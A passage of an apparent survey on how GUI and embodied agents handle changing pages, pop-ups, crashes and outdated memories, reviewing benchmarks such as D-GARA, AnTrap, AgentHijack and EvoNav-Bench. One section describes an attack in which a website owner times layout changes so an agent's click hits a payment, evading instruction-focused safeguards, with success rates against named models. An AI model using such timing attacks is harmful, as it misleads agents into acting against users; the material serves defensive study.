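In DynWeb's layout-change tasks, success depended on how an agent clicked, regardless of what input it received. Midscene and Browser-Use both receive the DOM and screenshots, but Midscene converts its choice into a point on the screen and failed all five tasks, while Browser-Use acts on the element itself and passed all five.

When an agent clicks on a coordinate, the browser sends the click to whatever is at that point when the click arrives. If something else has replaced the button the agent saw there, the click usually still registers, and the agent gets no error message. It may discover the mistake only from its next screenshot, if at all.

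An element reference, by contrast, normally moves with its button, and if the element has disappeared, the action usually fails with an error. Selenium is a widely used tool for controlling browsers, and its guide *Understanding Common Errors* describes two such errors. A "stale element reference" error means that Selenium can no longer find the element in the current DOM. An intercepted click error means that something else, such as a pop-up, covers the element. Selenium checks for this before clicking and reports the error instead of pressing whatever is on top.

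Playwright's *Auto-waiting* describes similar checks in another browser tool. Before a click, Playwright waits until the reference matches exactly one element and the element is visible, has stopped moving, is enabled and isn't covered by anything else. If these conditions aren't met within the time limit, the action fails with an error. In the Forbes example, an agent using such a tool would probably get an error, which would at least give it a reason to look again.

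Unix programs can also refer to a file in two ways. A path name works like a screen coordinate, because the system looks up what it refers to each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, which the system issues when a program opens a file, works more like an element reference, because it stays attached to that file even if someone makes the path name point elsewhere. Bishop and Dilger conclude that a binding flaw cannot arise between two steps that both use the descriptor.

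Element references are less secure than file descriptors in one respect. After a stale-reference error, a program often searches for the element again using a stored description, such as its label or position in the page. Selenium warns that this description may match a different element after a change. For example, if a program looks for "the first item in the list" and an advertisement has moved to the top, it will find the advertisement, and the agent will click it without getting an error.

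A reference also can't protect an agent when the element stays the same but its meaning changes. Bishop and Dilger distinguish between a file name coming to point to another object and the object itself changing. A price change on a ticket page is of the second kind. The buy button is still in place, visible and enabled, so it would pass every check that Selenium and Playwright make, and the agent would pay $700. This is why the three agents that handled every layout change did no better than the others on prices and stock levels.

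To catch such a change, the agent has to check the price or the other facts behind its decision again just before it acts.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate manipulation

A change to a web page can cause an agent to make a mistake even when nobody designed it to. In the DynWeb tests, seven of the ten agents followed the wrong promotion on eBay and Amazon when a carousel turned at the wrong moment. Advertisements, cookie notices and price updates are also common on the web, and any of them can cause the same error.

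Someone who controls a page can also cause such a change on purpose. In the attack Jiang and colleagues describe, the attacker runs a website that the agent visits but has no access to the agent, its instructions or the browser. The page contains no hidden text meant to mislead the model, and it works normally for human visitors. The agent reasons correctly about what it saw, so a safeguard that checks only for suspicious instructions or faulty reasoning doesn't detect the attack.

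The probability calculation doesn't apply when an attacker changes the page deliberately, because the timing is no longer random. An accidental change usually sends the click somewhere useless, but an attacker can choose the moment and will pick a target that matters, such as a payment. Shortening the gap between looking and clicking reduces accidental errors roughly in proportion, but it helps much less against an attacker who can still time a change to fall within the gap.

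*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, a preprint by a single researcher from April 2026, measured how often a deliberate change one second after the screenshot sent a desktop agent's click to the wrong target. Each figure in the table is the share of 45 trials in which this happened.

| What changed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covered the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
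| A window covered the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| The page changed without looking different | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Two milder changes redirected none of Claude's clicks. A small banner in a corner of the screen was too far from the button to interfere. When a dialog box appeared in the middle of the screen, Claude usually reported that it could not continue instead of clicking, which avoided a wrong click but left the task unfinished.

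The result for Qwen3.6-plus in the second row probably reflects poor aim rather than resistance. Its clicks landed slightly below the new window. That window covered the whole button, so the same clicks would presumably have missed the button even if nothing had changed. In the third test, where the click didn't have to be precise, Qwen's clicks went to the wrong target every time. GPT-4o also tended to aim too low, so its 57.8% calls for the same caution.

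The trials with a covered button and those with an invisible change all used closely related versions of one checkout page, so the percentages are weak evidence about other programs or websites. They also apply only when a change has already happened at the worst moment. The trials do show that these three models, each from a different developer, had no protection once that happened.

The last row of the table matters most for possible remedies. A second screenshot taken just before the click would show a window covering the button. But if the page behaves differently while looking the same, an agent that relies on screenshots alone can't detect the change, however quickly it looks.

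## How well do computer-use agents handle pop-ups, crashes and moving content?

If a low-battery warning opens after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks, the click can land on the warning instead of the button underneath. But most warnings stay on the screen, so the next screenshot shows them. The agent then has to recognize the warning, close it and return to its task. Recovering from an app crash takes more work, because the agent has to reopen the app, find its way back and work out which earlier steps to repeat.

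### A pop-up in a recording and a pop-up on a live phone

Researchers can test part of this ability with recordings. For *GUI-Robust*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded volunteers doing 5,318 tasks on 392 websites and desktop programs. In 200 of the tasks, something goes wrong: a click has no effect, a page loads slowly, the network fails, or a login page, CAPTCHA, advertisement or cookie notice appears. At each step, the agent receives the task, the recorded screenshot and a list of its earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Besides clicking and typing, it can wait or ask a human for help. It solves a task only if every action and click position matches the recording.

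UI-TARS-1.5-7B and CogAgent-9B, two models trained to operate screens, solved 21.6% and 14.4% of 302 ordinary tasks, but only 4.7% and 2.1% of 197 tasks with an anomaly. The two groups contain different tasks, so the anomalies may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o solved almost nothing in either group because it rarely clicked in the right place, but it chose the correct action in 56% of steps in the ordinary tasks and 55% of steps in the tasks with an anomaly.

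A recording stays the same whatever the agent does. If the agent clicks on an advertisement instead of closing it, a live page would take it to the advertiser's site. In a recording, the next screenshot shows the advertisement already closed, so the agent never has to find its way back. Recordings can also be too strict, since an agent that closes the pop-up in a different but equally good way fails the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are static and accept only one path through each task, and they plan a live version.

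*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead triggers the events on a running, simulated Android phone. The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight popular apps for shopping, social media, video, maps and travel. A program reads Android's structured description of each screen and opens a dialog when certain words appear, such as the labels on a map app's driving page. About 71% of the events concern the network, the battery or overheating. The rest are crashes and freezes, permission requests, and prompts to update an app or give feedback.

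If the agent grants the map app's request for location access, the phone switches to the settings screen, and if it refuses, the app closes. The program checks the state of the screen to determine success, so the agent can take detours and correct its mistakes, but it fails if it declares the task finished too early.

### What an interruption costs on a phone

Chen and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without interruptions. They report each model's success rate under both conditions and the share of its uninterrupted successes that it repeated when interrupted. The numbers of successes lost and gained in this table follow from those figures.

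| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Successes lost | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 32 of 122 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 35 of 105 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 49 of 105 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 40 of 77 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55 of 91 | 5 |

Success rates fell by an average of 17.5 points. The two models trained specifically to operate screens, UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI, lost the largest shares of their successes. But a low-battery warning is unlikely to help an agent, so most of the gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, and some of the losses must be too. Chance could explain the difference between GPT-4o's 35 losses and 22 gains, but not the difference between AgentCPM-GUI's 55 losses and 5 gains.

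Much of the agents' success in handling dialogs depended on being able to dismiss them. Agents usually chose "Close", so Chen and colleagues also tested dialogs that offered only a longer route, such as "Install Now", which required the agent to complete the installation and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 96% of its successes when the dialog had two buttons and 41% when it had only one. For AgentCPM-GUI, the figures were 82% and 9%.

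### Which failures can an agent train away?

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 tasks on an emulated phone that extends AndroidWorld, an earlier set of 116 tasks. It adds ten kinds of disturbance, called traps, in four layers. State traps alter the screen. Thinking traps give the agent a false or outdated screenshot for one step. Action traps change what the agent does, for example by moving its click. Round traps disrupt several steps in a row.

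Gan and colleagues directly test how agents handle stale information by showing them an outdated screenshot. They later remove the screenshot from the agent's history but keep what the agent wrote in response, so the agent has to continue correctly even though its own notes describe a screen that no longer exists or never did. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 72.9% to 60.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.2% to 66.9%.

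Each of the 16 models lost between 4.3 and 15.4 points on average across the traps. Humans completed 94.1% of tasks without traps and at least 92.4% with each of the six kinds of trap that could be tested on people, so the tasks remained feasible. Models that reason at length before acting did better overall but lost about as much. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1 points and the ordinary version lost 5.8.

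Gan and colleagues then trained two small models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task eight times, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that did better than the average of the eight. One version trained on undisturbed tasks. Ten others each trained on tasks with one kind of trap and were tested on that same kind. The table gives success rates in per cent for one of the two models, GUI-Owl-7B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison. The last figure in the first row is an average over the ten trap-trained versions.

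| Trap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GUI-Owl-7B | After ordinary practice | After practice with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Unexpected window or app switch | 64.8 | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| Part of the screen fails to load | 66.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| False or outdated screenshot | 66.9 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 45.8 |
| Agent led to "see" things that are not there | 72.0 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 64.0 |
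| Click lands in the wrong place | 69.9 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 |
| Wrong type of action | 67.8 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Action differs from the agent's plan | 69.5 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| Screen stops responding | 63.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Jump to the home screen or another app | 63.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 |
| Same screens keep repeating | 61.9 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.4 |

Ordinary practice improved the model at ordinary tasks but did little to help it handle traps. Practice with traps helped most with faults confined to a single step, such as unexpected windows, where success rose by 11 points. It barely helped when the phone stopped responding, jumped to another app or kept repeating the same screens. The other model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

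Gan and colleagues conclude that training can largely deal with the single-step faults. Their figures support this for misplaced clicks and missing images, where the trained model's success rate came within 3 points of its rate without traps. With unexpected windows, the gap was still 15 points, down from 20 before training. With outdated screenshots, the gap did not shrink, because training improved success without traps more than it improved success with outdated screenshots.

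They also describe the multi-step failures as intrinsic limitations that training with traps cannot remove. Two models of about 7 billion parameters and one training method are a narrow basis for that claim. A jump to another app lowered GUI-Owl-7B's score by 37 points but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 11, so these failures vary between models.

AnTrap injects its traps at random points, so two models may encounter the same trap at different stages of a task. *AndroidReality* (2026), which also disturbs AndroidWorld tasks, removes this variation by pairing each task with one fixed disturbance for all eight agents it tests.

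### Disturbances on a desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine disturbances to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, which gives 3,321 disturbed tasks on a live virtual desktop. Sun and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows the success rates (%) of the best of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and of AgentHijack-Agent, an improved agent they built from it.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack-Agent |
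|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| Pop-up window | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Request to verify a login | 10.5 | 20.2 |
| Different screen resolution | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Overlapping windows from several apps | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| App minimized | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| Network disconnected | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Accidental click | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| Subtitles over the desktop | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Marks over the desktop | 23.3 | 27.3 |

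A pop-up cost UI-TARS-1.5-7B more than half its successes, while an accidental click or marks on the screen cost it very little. Over the nine disturbances, its success averaged 18.1%, a loss of 6.1 points. (The published average of 18.7% also includes the undisturbed runs.)

Sun and colleagues treat the missing network and the login request as faults in the starting state, not as mid-task changes. The login request can also require a password that the agent doesn't know, which even a highly capable agent couldn't get past. The missing network may have had little effect because many OSWorld tasks don't need one.

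AgentHijack-Agent combines further training on disturbed tasks with an "onlooker", a second model that summarizes changes on the screen. The onlooker also checks the starting state and requests a restart if something is wrong. Sun and colleagues took the training tasks from the same benchmark they used for testing, which may inflate the results. Even so, the average loss from disturbances shrank only from 6.1 to 5.5 points, because the new agent also did better without them. It handled pop-ups and login requests much better than the original model, but lost more points when the screen resolution changed.

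The six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 11% or less of the undisturbed tasks, so disturbances could lower their scores by at most 11 percentage points. The agents tested were also weak by current standards. Li and Shi (2026) note in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that screenshot agents have since passed 50% on OSWorld.

### When the information has gone by the next screenshot

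Other pages and programs change by design. A notification closes itself after a few seconds, a video keeps playing, and new mail pushes older messages down the list. An agent that takes one screenshot after each action may never see the information it needs.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a benchmark of 149 tasks in ten application areas, including a browser, office programs, email, a video player and a code editor. In some tasks, a warning or failed login interrupts the work. Others require the agent to use recent information, such as the last setting used, choose from a list that changes, or use something shown in a text or video. Of the models tested with up to 50 steps per task, Qwen3-VL-8B did best, scoring 15.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 8.7% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 8.1%.

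Liu and colleagues also built an agent, DynamicUI, that records the screen as a video. To avoid giving every frame to a model, DynamicUI first sorts the frames into three groups of similar images. One model writes a caption for the most typical frame in each group, and another rates how relevant the frame is to the task and how confident it is in that rating. If no frame scores high enough, DynamicUI doubles the number of groups and tries again. The agent then works from the best frames.

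Two further components work on the agent's history. One corrects the record when an action did not have the intended effect, and the other reviews progress and advises on the next step. DynamicUI solved 22.1% of the tasks with all components switched on and Qwen3-VL-8B as the main model.

The video accounts for only a small part of this gain. Selecting frames raised success from 15.1% to 17.4%, about three more tasks. Adding the reviewer raised it to 20.8%, and correcting the record added the last 1.3 points. The reviewer was GPT-5.4-mini, a different model from the one operating the computer. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own work instead, the complete system solved only 11.3% of tasks, fewer than the plain agent. DynamicUI's advantage therefore comes partly from consulting a second model.

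It is also unclear whether DynamicUI helps with information that passes quickly. It solved 15.4% of tasks triggered by the content of a text or video according to the paper's tables, but 19.2% according to the paper's main text. The plain agent solved 19.2%, so neither figure shows an improvement.

Li and Shi's DynaCU-Bench has 100 browser tasks, ten in each of ten families. In the four visual families, the agent watches a screencast, monitors a live dashboard, reads a rotating carousel or responds to notifications that disappear. In two others, it works in a document that someone else is editing or plays a game. In the remaining four, it follows a podcast, meeting, phone call or spoken interview. In one carousel task, the agent must count how many of five customer reviews contain a certain word, although the page shows only one at a time.

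The baseline agents received one screenshot per step and no sound. Each had one attempt at every task, with at most 15 steps and a time limit.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 |
| Grok-4-fast-reasoning | 19 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 18 |
| Fara-7B | 17 |
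| Grok-4 | 4 |

The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs from 29 to 48, so the order of the top three is not meaningful. The scores also understate how well these models cope with moving content, because roughly half the tasks require audio. Su and colleagues, who use the benchmark to test their monitoring method NightWatch, count only 49 tasks that don't. An agent without sound could hardly score much above 50, however well it followed the screen.

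Some of the tasks are easier than Li and Shi intended. Three models solved more than a third of the 100 tasks from static screenshots, although Li and Shi describe all of them as unsolvable that way. They note that a single screenshot of a dashboard often shows the value the agent needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82 tasks with AOI, their method for adding sound and images from between the actions.

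### When the task has a deadline

Grok-4's score of 4 was instead due to slow responses. Each call to the model took 80 to 180 seconds, so on harder tasks the time ran out after one or two steps. Two faster Grok models solved 19 and 25 tasks under the same conditions, though one was also newer.

Meta's benchmark *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in simulated everyday apps, such as email and shopping, where events occur whether or not the agent does anything. For example, a message may arrive while the agent is doing something else and change what it has to do. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, the clock runs continuously in all 1,120 scenarios, and many require the agent to act at a certain time or when a certain event occurs.

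On *Gaia2*, GPT-5 set to reason at length scored highest overall, solving 42% of scenarios on the first attempt, but it failed on the time-sensitive ones. Kimi-K2, the best open-source model tested, reached 21%. Long reasoning may well have helped GPT-5 with the other scenarios and hurt it on the time-sensitive ones, because time keeps passing while the model reasons. Agents in *Gaia2* act through tool calls, so this problem is not limited to agents that operate a screen.

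### Missing the event, following it or losing the task

The failed runs in these studies suggest that agents go wrong in several distinct ways, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the agent misses an event that happens between screenshots. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a message about a cache error appears briefly, with an instruction to refresh the page. The ordinary agent takes its next screenshot after the message has gone and keeps clicking the login button. More frequent observation could fix this, but it would not have helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B in one of Yang and colleagues' recordings, where a login page was visible. The model chose to click the link to the site it was trying to reach. On the live site, that click would have led back to the login page.

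In other cases the agent notices the event and responds to it instead of continuing its task. Sun and colleagues describe agents that clicked on a pop-up even though it did not cover the button they needed. In another run, a simulated accidental click opened a menu while UI-TARS-1.5-7B was creating a file, and the model turned its attention to the menu. When something else closed a window, the model also mistook this for the result of its own last action. An agent that makes this mistake may try to undo a step that was correct.

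An agent can also handle the interruption and still fail the task. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. Then it pressed the search button without typing the term again. The current screenshot showed a suggestion from the app in the search box, but GPT-4o's outdated record of its own actions still listed the term as entered.

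Chen and colleagues conclude that past actions had too much influence on the model. Gan and colleagues suspect nearly the opposite, that agents focus on the current screen and neglect what happened before. Both explanations may be right, for different failures. An agent stuck in a loop needs its history to recognize screens it has already seen, while an agent recovering from a crash has to discard the parts of its history that the crash undid. But the first explanation rests on a single run, the second is a hypothesis, and neither group tested its explanation by changing what the agent could remember.

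### Which scores can be compared

With disturbances or moving content, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 4.7% of tasks in GUI-Robust, 8.1% in DynamicGUIBench, 18.1% in AgentHijack and 21.8% in AnTrap. The differences come from the tests, since the model was the same each time. For example, GUI-Robust accepts only one path, while AnTrap counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The model's published scores also vary on the same undisturbed OSWorld tasks, from 24.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests to 27.2% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which allowed more steps.

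A drop in score is easier to interpret than a raw score, but only D-GARA, AnTrap and AgentHijack run the same tasks with and without disturbances. DynamicGUIBench, DynaCU-Bench and Gaia2 have no undisturbed version of their tasks, so an agent may score low on them because the content moved too fast or because the task was hard anyway.

Losses on different benchmarks can't be compared directly either. GPT-4o lost 8.6 points to interruptions in D-GARA, and the much newer GPT-5.4 lost 8.7 points to traps in AnTrap. But most of D-GARA's events are network, battery and overheating alerts, which an agent can often just dismiss, while AnTrap's average gives equal weight to each kind of trap, including those that last for several steps. The similar losses therefore don't show that OpenAI's models failed to improve between the two.

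## Do agents follow maps, memories and plans that no longer hold?

A household robot that remembers which cupboard holds the mugs can go straight there, while a robot without a memory has to search the kitchen. But if someone has moved the mugs to the dishwasher, the first robot goes to the wrong place and may do worse than the one that searched from the start.

The robot can trust the stored location, check it, or discard it and search from scratch. A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the location is out of date, c the cost of going there to look, and S the cost of a full search. Discarding the memory costs S. Checking it costs c, plus a full search if the mugs have gone:

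expected cost of checking = c + pS

Checking the cupboard first takes less time on average than starting with a full search if p < 1 − c/S, where p is the chance that the mugs have moved, c is the time to walk to the cupboard and S is the time a full search takes. If the walk takes 10 seconds and a full search takes 60, checking first is faster unless p is above 83%. A robot that trusts the location without checking also spends c on the walk, but with probability p it reaches for a mug that isn't there.

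The calculation assumes that a wrong guess only wastes time and that the robot can tell whether the mugs are there. Both assumptions can be wrong. For example, if the robot has recorded that a patch of ice is safe to walk on, it can't safely check by walking onto it.

### A false memory beside a correct map

Sun and Zhang tested claims of this kind in *When Memory Lies* (August 2026). Their language-model agents have at most 50 steps to cross a simulated frozen lake of 8 × 8 cells from one corner to the opposite one. About a quarter of the cells are holes at the start, and stepping into one ends the run.

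The agent's memory contains one sentence for each of the 64 cells, recording whether the cell is safe ice or a hole. A program collects these entries on random walks over the original grid and fills in any cells the walks missed, so every entry is correct at first. Then some of the ice turns into holes and some holes freeze over, but the memory stays the same. The changes always leave a route to the goal.

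There are three levels of change. At the scattered level, five to seven random cells change before the agent sets out, making 9.4% of the entries false. At the clustered level, the changes fall close together and make 14.1% false. At the third level, the grid changes while the agent walks, with a 70% chance at every fifth step that two more cells flip. By the end, 14.3% of the entries are false.

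The agent also sees the whole current grid at every step, so it doesn't need the memory. A simple route-finding program could cross the lake from that grid alone. The test therefore isolates the harm false memories do, but it can't measure how useful a good memory would be in a building where most rooms are out of sight.

Sun and Zhang tested the agent with no memory, with all 64 memory entries, and with only the entries left after one of two checks. In the single check, the model looks through all the entries at once and removes any that contradict the current grid. In the batch check, which they call OMCD, it examines ten entries at a time and repeats the check whenever the grid changes. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, then the percentage that ended in a hole, for the clustered level with the grid written as text. The rest ran out of steps. Each cell covers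 250 runs.

| Model | No memory | All entries | Single check | Batch check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8 / 28.0 | 14.4 / 74.4 | 16.0 / 66.0 | 32.8 / 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 / 30.0 | 40.4 / 49.6 | 48.8 / 34.8 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0 / 8.0 | 80.0 / 12.0 | 78.0 / 10.0 | 82.0 / 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.2 / 1.6 | 74.8 / 21.6 | 83.2 / 10.0 | 83.2 / 10.0 |

With the full memory, GPT-4o fell into a hole 2.7 times as often as with no memory, even though the current grid showed every hole. Across all levels, its fatal runs lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it followed the memory straight into newly formed holes. The harm varied a lot between models and was slight for Qwen3.6-Plus. But in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and level, agents died more often with the full memory than with none.

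Checking the memory removed much of this harm but didn't make the memory clearly worth having. At all three levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often with no memory. GPT-4o did 4 to 7 points better with the batch-checked memory than with none, perhaps because the grid was easier for it to use when sentences repeated what the grid showed.

The study did not test a memory rebuilt after the change. The closest condition used the true state of the grid to remove all the false entries, and only those, from GPT-4o's memory. At the two heavier levels, this raised success by 18 to 24 points over the full memory. The result was within 2 points of that from the model's own batch check, so more accurate checking would have gained little. GPT-4o still failed in about two thirds of the runs at the clustered level, and Sun and Zhang attribute the remaining failures mainly to choosing actions poorly.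 That is plausible, since GPT-4o also failed in most runs at this level when it had no memory.

They also argue that GPT-4o stepped into holes after it had removed the false entries about them. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on the check's high overall accuracy in those runs. The check could still have missed the one entry that mattered, and in their appendix they attribute some late deaths to entries it had missed. The figures for GLM-5.1 also need caution, because its success rates without memory, with the single check and with the batch check are identical at all three levels. That is unlikely to happen by chance in separate sets of 250 runs.

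### Objects that move while the robot is elsewhere

A robot in a house can't see every room at once, so memory is useful to it. *EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefit and the harm of memory. Each task takes place in one simulated house and has three to five stages, and in each stage the robot has to find a different object from a short description. Between stages, there is a 50% chance that a program rearranges one room without notifying the robot, normally out of its sight. The program moves either everything in the room or one large object, such as a desk, along with everything on it.

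Most of what the robot remembers stays correct. In a typical task, fewer than a fifth of the objects move, and 62% of the targets are still where they started.

Wang and colleagues tested three existing navigation agents and three simple strategies that closely correspond to trusting, discarding and checking the robot's memory. The trusting robot keeps every stored object location, but it redraws its map of free floor space when a new view contradicts the map. The discarding robot erases everything at the start of each stage. The checking robot goes to the stored location and deletes the entry if the object isn't there.

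The table shows success rates in per cent on 365 stages in 90 houses. A robot succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of the target. In the first three columns of figures, the simulator identifies the objects in view, while in the last the robot recognizes them with vision models. The columns for moved and unmoved targets cover only stages in which the house could already have changed.

| Strategy or agent | Target moved | Target not moved | All stages | All stages, own recognition |
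|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Frontier-Update) | 54.1 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 42.2 |
| Discard (Stage-Reset) | 60.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 46.8 |
| Check (Fail-then-Update) | 68.8 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 49.0 |
| MSGNav | 51.4 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| 3D-Mem | 40.4 | 56.0 | 47.7 | 44.1 |
| UniGoal | 12.8 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 12.9 |

When the simulator identifies the objects, trusting beats discarding by 3.7 points if the target has stayed put and loses to it by 6.5 points if the target has moved. The two strategies would succeed equally often if a share p of the targets had moved, where

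3.7 × (1 − p) = 6.5 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.36. Trusting therefore gives more successes only if fewer than about 36% of the targets have moved. The benchmark's share is 38%, so the two strategies come out almost level overall.

When the robot has to recognize objects itself, trusting its memory is only 0.6 points better for unmoved targets and 14.6 points worse for moved ones, so the break-even share of moved targets falls to about 4%. These shares are rough, since a gap of a few points is only a handful of stages. Still, they suggest that the value of a memory depends on how well the robot recognizes objects as well as on how often people move them. A robot that misidentifies objects stores its mistakes along with the correct locations, and erasing the memory removes both.

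When the simulator identified the objects, the checking robot outperformed the other agents. By Wang and colleagues' figures, it did slightly better on moved targets than on unmoved ones, though they write that every method did worse on moved targets. It lost much of its advantage when it had to recognize objects itself. It then succeeded with 52.3% of moved targets but only 47.9% of unmoved ones, slightly below the trusting robot's 50.0%. A plausible reason is that it sometimes reaches the right place, fails to recognize the object and deletes a correct entry. MSGNav, which has several safeguards against recognition errors, did best when agents had to recognize objects themselves.

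Agents that keep old locations fail mainly by walking to a place the target has left. In two of the example runs, the robot that relies on the old location heads there while the target is elsewhere in the house. In another run, it finds the target after exploring further.

### Where to look once the object has gone

A robot that checks for the mug and finds it gone still doesn't know where it is now. It has to search, and in a large house the search can take most of the effort. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2026) try to shorten this search in *HitMem*.

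The Dyna-THOR benchmark has 60 tasks in 12 simulated rooms. The robot first explores the room and builds its memory. Before it acts, another agent moves objects that the task requires. In one task, the robot has to put a remote control in a box and the box on an armchair, but the other agent has already carried the box from beside the television to a sofa. The robot has 500 steps to finish.

HitMem stores which piece of furniture each object rests on and gives each entry an activeness score that falls with time:

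A = exp(−λ(t − T_last))

Here t is the current time, T_last is when the robot last saw the object, and λ sets how fast the score falls. For furniture, λ is zero, because furniture seldom moves. For smaller objects, λ is positive, but lower in larger homes, where the robot returns to each room less often. The robot ranks possible targets by this score and how well they match the description, then goes to the highest-ranked one.

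If the object isn't there, HitMem deletes the entry and plans a search. It uses any sightings of the other agent to estimate which way the object went and ignores furniture in the opposite direction. It then visits the remaining furniture, from most to least likely to hold such an object. In one run, the robot checks a sofa for a missing book, then finds it on an armchair.

HitMem completed 51.7% of the tasks, and the next best method, DynaMem, completed 35.0%. DynaMem also updates its memory as the robot moves, but when an object is missing it searches everywhere and often runs out of steps. ConceptGraphs and DELTA, which never update their memories, completed 11.7% and 3.3%. Tang and colleagues report that those few successes came when an object had moved so little that the robot could still see it from the old location.

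Tang and colleagues also switched off parts of HitMem. The robot completed 43.3% of the tasks without the activeness score, and 31.7% without both the score and the guided search. It still completed 46.7% without sightings of the other agent, by relying on which furniture was likely, and 40.0% with the sightings but no knowledge of likely furniture. These last two results differ by only four of the 60 tasks, so they don't firmly establish which clue matters more.

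The activeness score uses age as a sign that an entry is wrong, although an old record can still be true. Tang and colleagues found that when the score fell too quickly in homes with several rooms, the robot gave too little weight to correct memories of rooms it hadn't visited recently, and success dropped sharply. HitMem therefore lowers an entry's priority with age but deletes it only after a new observation shows that it is wrong.

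Many of the remaining failures seem to have little to do with memory. In one, the robot searched in the right direction but did not recognize a thin plate on the dining table. In another, it never detected the rubbish bin, and in a third, it mistook a mug for the cup it was supposed to use. The benchmark has no version in which the objects stay put, so the scores don't show how many tasks HitMem would have failed anyway.

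### When the robot has already seen the change

In the tests so far, the robot either saw the current state in full or had to discover a change that happened out of sight. An agent can also go to the wrong place even when its own records show that something has moved. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,052 tasks of this kind, called dynamic tracking.

The agent receives a record of earlier activity in a simulated home, typically about 80 steps long. During these steps, an object moves or changes. In one example, a book goes from a bed to a box and then to a desk. On average, 46 steps of unrelated activity follow the last relevant event. The agent then has to act on the object's latest location or state in no more than eight actions. The record contains the answer, so the agent doesn't need to check or search. The task is difficult because the record also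 contains outdated answers.

The next table gives success rates and the share of tasks in which the agent went to an outdated or otherwise wrong location before reaching the right one. "Full record" means the model received the whole history as text, plus the current image.

| Agent | Success | Went to a wrong location |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, full record | 53.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, full record | 46.7% | 42.5% |
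| GPT-5.4-mini, full record | 25.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem | 72.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with EMem | 58.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with MIRIX | 20.0% | 77.9% |

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score of any model that worked from the full record. Adding TeleMem, a separate memory system, almost tripled the success of the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini and gave the highest score overall. Because TeleMem left the model itself unchanged, much of GPT-5.4-mini's trouble was in picking the current fact out of a long record.

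But adding a memory system is not enough by itself. GPT-5.4-mini did worse with MIRIX and two other memory systems than with the plain record. Liang and colleagues' EMem overwrites an object's old location when the agent learns of a new one but keeps other facts about the object. Removing the part that does this lowered EMem's success rate from 58.1% to 46.1%.

A system that tracks locations well can still be poor at remembering other things. In another set of tasks, the agent has to remember that an earlier action failed, for instance because a drawer was locked. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 4.2% of these tasks with TeleMem, compared with 19.0% with the plain record.

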